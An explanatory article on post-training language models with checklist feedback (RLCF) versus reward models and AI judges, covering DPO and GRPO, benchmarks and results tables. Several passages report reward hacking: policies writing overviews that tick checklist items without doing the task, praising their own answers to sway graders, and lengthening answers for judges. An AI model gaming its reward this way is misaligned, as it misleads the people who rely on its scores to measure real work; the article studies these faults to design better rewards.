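# Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback compared with reward models

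## Four ways to score a response: reward models, single-score judges, checklists and programs

Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback trains a language model with rewards that depend on which yes/no requirements its responses satisfy. A person or another language model writes a short list of these requirements for each instruction. The older source of rewards is the reward model, a network that learns from comparisons of responses and then scores any response with a single number.

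Checklist feedback and reward models are both used in post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of the next word into an assistant that does what users ask. The model in training, called the policy, generates responses to instructions. A scorer gives each response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from March 2022. The recipe is to imitate human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training takes 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026, up from 5% at the start of 2024. A program can supply the reward when an answer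 is plainly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics. Most requests have no answer key, and the choice of scorer for them is still open.

### One response, four scores

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an instruction to explain why the moon is visible during the day, in a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation", keeping each explanation to 20 words. The instruction sets requirements for content, layout and length. Suppose the policy returns a correct and tidy table, but one explanation has 27 words. The scores below are invented, but their form is typical.

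| Scorer | What it returns for the moon table |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 3.1 |
| Single-score judge (a language model prompted to give one overall mark) | 90 out of 100 |
| AI judge with a checklist | Answers the question correctly: yes. Table with the two columns: yes. No explanation over 20 words: no |
| Verifier programs (short pieces of code, one per checkable requirement) | Table with the two columns: pass. Word limit: fail. Correctness: no program can check it |

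The reward model's 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same instruction. The judge's 90 is on a 100-point scale, but it doesn't show why the response lost ten points. The checklist shows which requirement failed, and a trainer can convert its three verdicts into a reward of two thirds by giving partial credit, or zero by requiring every item to pass.

Real scores can differ more sharply than these. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025), which introduced the training method RLCF (Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback), reports scores for two responses to a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One was a correct translation and the other a jumble of fragments in several languages. A single-score judge gave both 100 out of 100, and so did a verifier program.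 The same judge model, using a two-item checklist, gave them 95.2 and 0.0. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also scored the correct translation higher, at 25.5 to 0.0, but it gave 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences containing the word "dense", which the checklist judge scored within a point of each other. On another prompt, the single-score judge did catch the garbled answer. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

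### How a reward model learns, and why it gives no reasons

To build a reward model, engineers start from a copy of a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Human labelers (or a language model standing in for them) read an instruction with two responses and pick the better one. The network then learns to give the winner the higher number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

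$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The loss is large when the model assigns a low probability to the labeler's choice. If $y_w$ scores two points above $y_l$, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If $y_w$ scores two points below $y_l$, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

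This procedure doesn't record why a response won. One labeler may have rejected an answer for a factual error and another for its tone, but the training data record both rejections the same way. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". The network has to infer what the choices had in common, so anything that correlates with winning can affect the score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between a response's length and its reward. It also notes that labelers disagree so often that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out at 60 to 70%.

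The scale is also arbitrary. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one instruction doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the loss. An answer to the moon question and a requested poem can therefore both score 3.1 and differ in quality.

### Judges, checklists and programs

An AI judge needs only a prompt, not training on comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can also explain its score, which a reward model cannot, although a training algorithm normally uses only the number. In the same study, the researchers padded 23 answers with a rephrased copy of a list the answers already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded version better in 91.3%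 of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. GPT-4 also gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when two very similar answers swapped places. Those judges are now old, but a newer judge that gives a single score must still decide what matters in each response and how much.

A checklist settles the first part of that decision in advance. Viswanathan and colleagues define it as a series of yes/no questions, where a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. There is some evidence that people grade more consistently with such questions. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three language-processing experts grade responses from five models, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then requirement by requirement. The experts agreed more with the second method, especially on the harder instructions.

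Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 as the grader, on 100 cases where experts had decided whether a response met all its constraints. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 88% of cases when it graded each constraint separately, using a prompt that showed how the instruction had grown one constraint at a time. Without that history, it agreed in 79%. When it instead gave a general quality score from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counted as full compliance, it agreed in 67%. Part of that last gap arises because GPT-4 was scoring overall quality, and a good response can still break a constraint. The researchers also chose the cut-off at 5 themselves. Checklists have a weakness too, because they give no reward for qualities that no item mentions. This makes room for reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without better work.

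Language models are poor at counting letters and words, so the "no" on the 20-word limit is the kind of verdict that an AI judge gets wrong. A verifier program gets it right every time if its author foresaw how responses would look. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an email that had to end with the line "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model put that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type would make it fail a plain text match. A program usually can't check correctness, tone or relevance.

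### From scores to training: DPO and GRPO

A score changes nothing until an algorithm acts on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, learns from preference pairs collected beforehand. In the checklist experiments, researchers sample two responses to each instruction, let the scorer decide which is better, and store the pair. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)\right]$$

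where $p(y)$ is the probability that the policy generates response $y$ to the instruction, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before training. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from that reference. The formula has the shape of the reward-model loss, with $\beta \log(p/p_0)$ in the place of the score $r$. Rafailov and colleagues derive the swap from the usual goal of maximizing reward minus a penalty for drift. For the policy that best meets this goal, the log-ratio equals the reward up to a term that depends on the instruction alone, and the term cancels in the difference between two responses. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

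DPO uses only which response in a pair scored higher. If the preferred response meets three requirements, it makes no difference whether the other meets two or none. Two scorers can therefore produce different policies under DPO only if they order some pairs differently or cause researchers to keep different pairs.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the scores themselves. For each instruction the current policy generates a group of $G$ fresh responses, the scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ receives the advantage

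$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on the size of each step and a penalty for drift. The group average replaces a second network, often as large as the policy, that the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs to predict rewards.

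The rule for combining items matters much more here. Suppose four attempts at the moon table satisfy three, two, two and one of its three requirements. With partial credit, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With an all-or-nothing reward, they are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others, so the two near misses are penalized as much as the worst attempt. If no response in the group satisfies everything, every all-or-nothing reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that instruction. The same happens when a judge gives every response 100.

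Sampling new responses during training has a benefit separate from the choice of scorer. *DeepSeekMath* tested two versions of a simple method that trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers. The version that sampled answers from the current policy outperformed the one that sampled them before training, mostly late in the run. Differences between DPO and GRPO results therefore can't be attributed to the scorer alone.

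### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in these experiments. Five test the finished policy, and the sixth, RewardBench, tests scorers. Two of the five, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare whole answers. The experiments use the version of AlpacaEval from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). Arena-Hard comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) and is drawn from real users' prompts.

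| Benchmark | What it tests | Who or what grades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction, such as word counts and keywords | Programs | Share of instructions followed, or of prompts with all instructions followed |
| InFoBench | 500 instructions split into 2,250 yes/no questions | AI judge, question by question | Share of questions answered yes |
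| FollowBench | 820 instructions at five levels, with one more constraint at each level | AI judge, constraint by constraint; programs for closed-ended tasks | Soft and hard satisfaction rates; CSL |
| AlpacaEval | 805 typical user instructions | AI judge, whole answer against a baseline model's | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user prompts | AI judge, whole answer against a baseline model's | Win rate |
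| RewardBench | Whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher | Answer key that people verified | Accuracy; guessing gives 50% |

IFEval's results come in a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a response if it passes once its bold and italic marks, first line or last line are removed. The cake email passes under this version, but a response that broke a word limit can pass too.

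FollowBench's two rates recur throughout the literature. Take $m$ instructions with $n$ constraints each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to instruction $i$ satisfies constraint $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The soft satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints that the responses satisfy. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that satisfy all their constraints. The two are equal with one constraint, but the hard rate falls below the soft rate as constraints are added. If a policy satisfied each constraint 90% of the time and missed at random, its hard rate would be 59% at five constraints. In practice, misses cluster in the same responses, which narrows the gap. Jiang and colleagues measured a soft rate of 72.3% and a hard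 rate of 61.9% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 at level five.

Consistent Satisfaction Levels (CSL) measures how many levels in a row a model satisfies completely, beginning at level one, averaged over the starting instructions. A model that succeeds at levels one, two and four of an instruction but fails at three gets a 2 for that instruction. The maximum is 5, and GPT-4 reached 3.3. Viswanathan and colleagues describe CSL as an expected proportion of constraints, which cannot be right because CSL can exceed 1.

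InFoBench and FollowBench measure nearly the same thing that a checklist reward does, so gains on them are the least surprising result of checklist training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure overall preference between two answers, which is closer to what a reward model learns, and they share some of a reward model's weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues found that one GPT-4 model's AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be brief and 64.3% when they asked for detail. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate the judge's preference if both answers were equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Arena-Hard's judge rates its preference on a five-point scale and compares each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first.

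RewardBench measures how often a scorer gives the better of two responses to an instruction the higher score. Its categories include ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

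## How checklist feedback becomes a training signal: the RLCF method of 2025

RLCF uses checklists to decide which of two responses to an instruction is better, then trains the policy on those decisions with DPO. Viswanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The main policy they trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that was already post-trained. A model about ten times its size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the checklists and graded the responses, and no person compared or scored responses for the training data.

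### Real requests and their checklists

The 130,000 instructions come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The RLCF team used requests as users had typed them, whereas several earlier projects on complex instructions had invented prompts and added explicit constraints. The team named the resulting set of instructions and checklists WildChecklists. A third party's copy on Hugging Face, *wildchecklists en shuffled*, includes a question about the 3D program Blender, a passage on the late Shang kings to translate into Chinese, and a request for a 2,500-word article on spiderweb tattoos with no conclusion and no sentence over 20 words.

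The 72-billion-parameter model turned each instruction into yes/no questions and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. One user asked for a script about the American television network UPN losing eight stations in eight major markets. The first two questions were whether the text is a script and whether it mentions that loss, and both had a weight of 100. One of the two sampled responses began by offering a script about "UPC". Its total score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other response scored 0.81.

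The weights usually matter less than the scale's range suggests, because the model seldom assigned low ones. Viswanathan and colleagues give a checklist for a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command at fire incidents. Its five items have weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. The top item accounts for 24% of the total and each of the bottom two for 18%, compared with 20% each if the weights were equal.

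### Writing items from the instruction or from observed failures

The researchers compared two ways of writing checklists. In the direct method, the model lists the instruction's requirements from the instruction alone. In the candidate-based method, the model also receives sample responses to the instruction, identifies how they fail, and writes items that would catch those failures.

For the earlier request for a table explaining why the moon is visible during the day, a direct checklist would probably repeat the stated requirements: a table, two columns, and no explanation over 20 words. If one sample response explained the phases of the moon instead, a candidate-based checklist could include a check that each row gives a reason for daytime visibility. The instruction implies that requirement, but a model may not list it unless it is given a response that fails to meet it.

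Both methods can produce poor items. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) is a later project that also trains on generated checklists, most of which have five to eight items. It gives examples of poor items for an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". "Is the response engaging?" is spurious because the user didn't ask for an engaging response. A single item that covers both Paris and the number of bullet points is under-decomposed, meaning that it combines requirements a judge should grade separately. WildChecklists also has under-decomposed items, such as one that requires a crossover film script to include all eight of the heroes the user named.

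To see whether the choice of method mattered, Viswanathan's team trained the same policy on each kind of checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | RLCF, direct checklists | RLCF, candidate-based checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction rate | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| FollowBench, soft satisfaction rate | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, average of four measures | 77.3 | 76.9 | 78.6 |
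| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 72.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |

On InFoBench, both kinds of checklist raised the score by about six points. On FollowBench, direct checklists raised hard satisfaction by 1.4 points and candidate-based ones raised it by 3.9. On IFEval, the policy trained on direct checklists scored slightly lower than before training, and three points lower on the strictest measure. The researchers' claim that candidate-based checklists are "crucial" to making RLCF work is fair for FollowBench but too strong for InFoBench. The IFEval gap is the least certain of the three because the researchers also report moderate variance between trained models on that benchmark.

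Viswanathan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. First, training may depend on detailed, objective checklists, which the candidate-based method is better at producing. Second, the policy had already learned to follow instructions in earlier post-training, so a checklist that restates the instruction may give it little new information.

Candidate-based checklists can miss failures that don't appear in any sample response. The policy also changes during training and can develop faults that the first samples didn't have. Later projects have tried to draw items from more sources. *RubricHub* (2026) combines items drawn from sample responses with items drawn from general principles, merges the output of several models and then makes the criteria harder. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds items during training by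 comparing the current policy's responses with those of a reference model. By March 2026, the software library *AutoChecklist* (2026) had sorted published methods of generating checklists into five types.

### The universal requirement

Policies trained only on generated checklists developed a habit of writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. These overviews can score well because many checklist items test whether the text covers or mentions something. If a user asks for a lesson plan with weekly goals and two exams, a paragraph promising weekly goals and two exams addresses every item but contains no plan the teacher can use.

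To fix this, RLCF adds one fixed item, the universal requirement, to every checklist. The response must address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and its tone must suit the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. An overview fails the directness requirement because it talks about the request instead of carrying it out. By the standard of *Soft-SVeRL*, this item should be split in two, since a response can be direct and still have the wrong tone.

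The universal requirement has a weight of 100, so its influence depends on the length of the checklist. The request to translate the passage on the Shang kings has two other items, each also weighted 100, so the universal requirement accounts for a third of the total. With twelve other items of equal weight, it would account for about 8%. It therefore protects least on long checklists, where a response can collect the most points by briefly mentioning everything.

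A fixed item also can't guard against every trick. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites earlier work in which policies learned to praise themselves, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and graders often believed them. Because the universal requirement covers qualities like relevance, a judge that accepts such a claim will raise the score. The universal requirement has nevertheless become a standard point of comparison. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to revise checklists during training, uses generic criteria modeled on it as one of its baselines.

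### Grading each item

Once an instruction has its checklist, the policy generates two responses to the instruction. The judge then reads the instruction, one response and one checklist item, and returns a score from 0 to 100, even though the items are phrased as yes/no questions. The researchers' prompt defines scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 and lets the judge use any number in between. A 75 is for a response that is acceptable at a professional level but could be slightly better. A response with a critical error gets a 0, even if the rest is good.

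The prompt illustrates these levels with a request for a vegan meat substitute and a factual, humorous explanation. The example item covers only factual detail, so a response with several facts about mushrooms and no joke gets 100, and a funny response with no facts gets 0. Item-level grading is meant to separate qualities in this way. But the prompt begins with three general criteria: whether the response meets the instruction's specific requests, stays on topic and suits the context. A judge that gives weight to these criteria may lower its score on an item because of an unrelated fault, so the item scores are probably less independent than intended.

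A language model's scores vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers sampled 25 scores for each item and took the mean. They set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a fairly high 1.3. With five items and two responses, one instruction requires 250 scores, and grading the full set took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Averaging removes much of the randomness. If single scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two responses on one item would have a standard deviation of 21 points with one score each and about 4 with 25. Averaging does not correct errors that the judge makes every time, such as consistently misreading an item.

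Verifier programs are meant to address some of those consistent errors, especially in counting and matching text. For each item, a language model decides whether a short Python function could check it, and writes the function if so. The researchers made this prompt very cautious. They ruled out any approximation, limited programs to syntax and format, and advised the model to decline "95% of the time". They also told it that a "reliable and cheap expert" would check the remaining items by hand, but no such expert took part, and the AI judge graded those items alone.

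The prompt includes two worked cases. In the first, the expert judges whether a history course plan specifies two mid-term exams and a final, because a plan can describe them in many ways. In the second, a program checks whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for characters from the Arabic script. Even this program is an approximation, because it would pass a text in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script. A program can also be too strict. If it applied the item "Is the generated text a 2500-word article?" literally, it would fail a 2,490-word article as completely as a 500-word one.

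A program returns 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let $\bar{j}_k$ be the mean of the judge's 25 scores on item $k$, and $v_k$ the program's result if the item has a program. The item's score is

$$s_k = \begin{cases} \bar{j}_k & \text{if item } k \text{ has no program} \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{j}_k + v_k\right) & \text{if it has one} \end{cases}$$

and the response's reward is the mean of its item scores, weighted by the importance weights $w_k$:

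$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This is a partial-credit reward, so a response can fail an item outright and still score well.

### An invented example

This example is invented, but it uses RLCF's arithmetic. A landlord asks for a warm note of exactly three sentences, telling tenants that the boiler will be off on Thursday morning. Response A has three sentences but is a little dry, while Response B is friendlier but has four. Programs can check the number of sentences and the word "boiler", and the judge assesses tone and the universal requirement.

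| Item | Weight | A: judge | A: program | A: item score | B: judge | B: program | B: item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Contains the word "boiler" | 80 | 95 | 100 | 97.5 | 95 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Warm tone | 60 | 70 | none | 70 | 90 | none | 90 |
| Universal requirement | 100 | 85 | none | 85 | 90 | none | 90 |

The weights add up to 340, so the two rewards are

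$$R_A = \frac{100(95) + 80(97.5) + 60(70) + 100(85)}{340} = 88.2$$

$$R_B = \frac{100(40) + 80(97.5) + 60(90) + 100(90)}{340} = 77.1$$

A scores 11 points higher than B, so it becomes the preferred response in the pair. Without the programs, B would have been preferred, with 88.2 points to A's 86.2, because the judge miscounted B's four sentences and gave them an 80. The "boiler" program doesn't affect the order, because both responses pass it and the judge scored them equally on that item. So without the sentence-count program, DPO would train the policy to prefer the note that broke the limit.

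A response that fails a check can still win its pair, because the program supplies only half of the item's score. If A had scored 20 for warmth and 60 on the universal requirement, its total would have been 72.1, and B would have won despite being one sentence too long. Whether that is a flaw depends on the request. A tenant would hardly notice a fourth sentence, but a form with a strict character limit might reject a text that is slightly too long.

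Averaging also limits the damage when a program is wrong. In the earlier Spanish translation example, the judge gave the garbled response 0 on both checklist items, but a program gave it 100 on one of them. The program most likely checked whether the text was in Spanish. Averaging the judge's and program's scores gives 50 on that item. The other item stays at 0, and both have a weight of 100, so the garbled response scores 25 overall. The correct translation scores above 95, so it still ranks higher.

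### Which pairs the policy learns from

After grading, the researchers discarded most of the pairs. They kept the 40% in which the two responses differed most on at least one item, which leaves about 52,000 of 130,000. For each pair, the quantity that counts is

$$d = \max_k \left| s_k^A - s_k^B \right|$$

the largest gap on any single item. The boiler pair has $d = 55$, from the sentence count.

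This rule can keep pairs that a comparison of totals would drop. In one hypothetical pair graded with the boiler checklist, one response scores 8 points higher on every item, so the totals also differ by 8. In another, the responses score the same on every item except warmth, where they differ by 40 points, and the totals differ by 7. A filter on totals would treat the two pairs almost alike. The item filter strongly favors the second, where the policy has one clear difference to learn from.

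RLCF selects pairs by their gap on a single item but picks the winner by weighted total, so the item that gets a pair through the filter doesn't always favor the winning response. Suppose A is 40 points better on warmth and 10 points worse on each of the other three items. The gap in warmth could put the pair in the training set, but B has the higher weighted total, by about one point. DPO would then push the policy toward B, the colder response.

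To test how much the filter contributed, Viswanathan and colleagues compared it with one that kept the pairs with the largest differences in total score, using training sets of several sizes. The two filters gave nearly the same results on FollowBench and InFoBench when 20% or 40% of the pairs were discarded, but performance dropped sharply on both benchmarks with either filter when 90% were discarded. The researchers conclude that the gains probably come from the checklist scores themselves, not from this way of selecting pairs. The drop at 90% also suggests that the policy benefits from closer comparisons, although a set that small has fewer examples of every kind.

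DPO then trains the policy to prefer the higher-ranked response in each remaining pair. A second model can learn from the stored pairs without generating or grading anything. This is called off-policy training because the responses come from a different policy. The NeurIPS version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that off-policy RLCF improved two models from other developers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. The team released WildChecklists, the trained models and the code.

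The original experiments didn't use checklist scores directly as rewards for fresh responses, as GRPO would. Viswanathan's team left that to future work, and other researchers have since tried it with the same data. *CARE* takes 10,000 WildChecklists entries, uses GPT-4.1 to write a reference answer for each, and checks those answers with two newer models. It then trains two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the resulting set, WildChecklist-9K, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct again as the judge.

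## Checklist feedback against reward models and single-score judges on five benchmarks

Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with other kinds of feedback by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times, each time with a different scorer. Each scorer judged pairs of the model's own responses to WildChat instructions, and the researchers trained the model on those judgments with DPO. The model trained with checklists followed instructions best, but one trained with a reward model did best on general chat.

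### One policy, five sources of preferences

The researchers removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They sampled the policy's responses at a temperature of 1.3, high enough to produce some garbled text. Each DPO run went through its pairs twice in batches of 1,024, which for RLCF's 52,000 pairs meant about 100 policy updates. A run took roughly three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

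Two of the scorers were open reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (Skywork) has 27 billion parameters and learns a single score. ArmoRM has 8 billion and combines scores for several qualities into one number. In July 2025, Skywork ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard and ArmoRM ranked 24th.

Two more scorers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that grades RLCF's checklists. As a single-score judge, it gave each response an overall score from 0 to 100, using almost the same prompt as in RLCF and also averaging over 25 samples. In the UltraFeedback setup, named after an earlier dataset, it rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. They also gave this baseline its own learning-rate schedule because that made it slightly stronger.

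A final baseline, distillation, used no scorer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered the instructions, and the policy learned to imitate its answers. This baseline tests whether the larger model helps more by grading responses than by giving examples.

The DPO runs trained on different sets of pairs. The reward-model runs kept the 40% of pairs in which the model's scores differed most, while RLCF kept the 40% with the largest gap on any one checklist item. So the scorer determined both which pairs were kept and which response in each pair was preferred.

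### The results

IFEval scores in the table are averages of the benchmark's four measures, and FollowBench scores are hard satisfaction rates averaged over five levels. "Style-controlled" Arena-Hard scores use a regression to remove the estimated effect of length and formatting on the judge.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
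|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Distillation | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **50.3** | **44.8** | **41.5** |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Single-score judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 or 72.6 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
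| RLCF | **78.6** | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023, for reference | 81.3 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 22.1 | 35.3 |

Among the trained policies, the one using RLCF scores highest on all three constraint-following benchmarks and second highest on Arena-Hard. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, RLCF ranks fourth of the five sources of preferences. The table supports the researchers' claim that only RLCF improved the policy on every benchmark, although its smallest gain was 0.9 points. Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter policy followed constraints less reliably than the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

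Three cells in the table differ from the preprint or fill a gap in it. The preprint gives Skywork's IFEval average as 76.0, but the four entries average 76.4. It omits the distilled policy's average, which is 69.8. The third cell, UltraFeedback's FollowBench score, is less certain. The preprint gives an average of 72.6, but the entries average 70.1. UltraFeedback's hard satisfaction rates at levels three, four and five (62.4, 63.5 and 54.9) are also identical to the single-score judge's, and they fit the judge's stated average of 70.3.

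The copying error is probably in the UltraFeedback row. At level three, that policy satisfied 82.5% of individual constraints, but supposedly only 62.4% of its responses satisfied all of them. That gap is 20 points, compared with 8 to 13 for every other version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at that level. The 72.6 may therefore be the correct average of entries that someone later overwrote. If so, UltraFeedback raised the FollowBench average by 1.2 points rather than lowering it by 1.3. RLCF stays at least 2.7 points ahead either way.

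### The same 72B model, used four ways

Four of the rows use the same larger 72B model to train the policy in different ways. On InFoBench, the policy scored 73.5 when trained to imitate the 72B model's answers, 76.1 when trained on its single scores, 80.0 when trained on its scores for four fixed qualities, and 84.1 when trained on its grades against a checklist written for each instruction. The four methods rank in the same order on Arena-Hard, where scores rise from 32.6 to 54.6.

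Imitation hurt the policy most, lowering its score by almost 19 points on Arena-Hard and 7.5 on IFEval, even though the answers came from a stronger model. Alibaba had already put this policy through extensive post-training, and further imitation may have overwritten some of what it had learned. DPO requires a smaller change because the policy generates both responses in each pair.

Training with the single-score judge lowered the policy's score on every measure in the table except style-controlled Arena-Hard, which rose from 42.8 to 44.4. In the researchers' examples, the judge gave only scores of 0 or 100. If its scores usually clustered like that, most pairs with a clear winner would have included one broken response. Such pairs can teach a policy to avoid gibberish, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seldom writes at normal temperatures, but they teach it little about word limits or missing details.

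Replacing UltraFeedback's four qualities with checklists raised scores by 4.0 points on IFEval, 4.1 on InFoBench and 1.8 on Arena-Hard, but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 1.6. The AlpacaEval loss is plausible if many everyday requests contain few explicit requirements, because a checklist rewards only what its items mention, while a fixed question about helpfulness applies to any request.

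These comparisons don't fully isolate the checklist's effect, because RLCF also used verifier programs and its own rule for selecting pairs. Cohere's *Soft-SVeRL* later ran a more controlled comparison with the same judge on both sides.

Checklists had less of an advantage when the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no post-training. RLCF raised its IFEval average from 38.7 to 46.2 and its InFoBench score from 74.8 to 80.5, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat did. But on FollowBench, fine-tuning reached a hard satisfaction rate of 55.8, compared with 51.7 for RLCF. The Arena-Hard score barely changed with RLCF, going from 19.6 to 19.4. RLCF without verifier programs scored higher on both benchmarks, with 55.3 on FollowBench and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. The base model had more to learn about ordinary answering, and the programs' pass-or-fail format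 checks may be a poor guide to that.

### Where the reward model wins

Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval is the largest that any reward model has over RLCF in the table, with its policy winning 44.8% of comparisons and RLCF winning 36.2%. Length control reduces the lead from 8.6 points to 4.4, so longer answers account for part of it. On Arena-Hard, Skywork leads by only half a point, or 1.9 points with style control.

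*Auto-Rubric* (2025), which presents another way of grading by explicit criteria, attributes Skywork's Arena-Hard result partly to "length-hacking". It cites a 4.8-point drop in the Skywork policy's score under style control. But the RLCF policy's score drops by 6.2 points and the untrained policy's by 8.5, so Skywork's gain over the untrained policy grows under style control, from 3.8 points to 7.5. The argument is stronger for AlpacaEval, where length control cuts Skywork's gain from 11.3 points to 5.3 and RLCF's from 2.7 to 0.9.

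Skywork had a cost in precise compliance, which shows up in the difference between IFEval's strict and loose versions. The published percentages can be converted back into counts out of 541 prompts:

- The untrained policy passed 392 prompts under the strict version and 406 under the loose one.
- The Skywork policy passed 368 and 410.
- The RLCF policy passed 393 and 418.

The Skywork policy met the underlying instructions slightly more often than before, but 42 of its responses passed only after a program removed formatting marks or the first or last line, up from 14. The most likely cause is that it learned to add introductions, closing remarks or formatting. People and AI judges often like these additions, but an introduction breaks an instruction to begin the answer with a given word.

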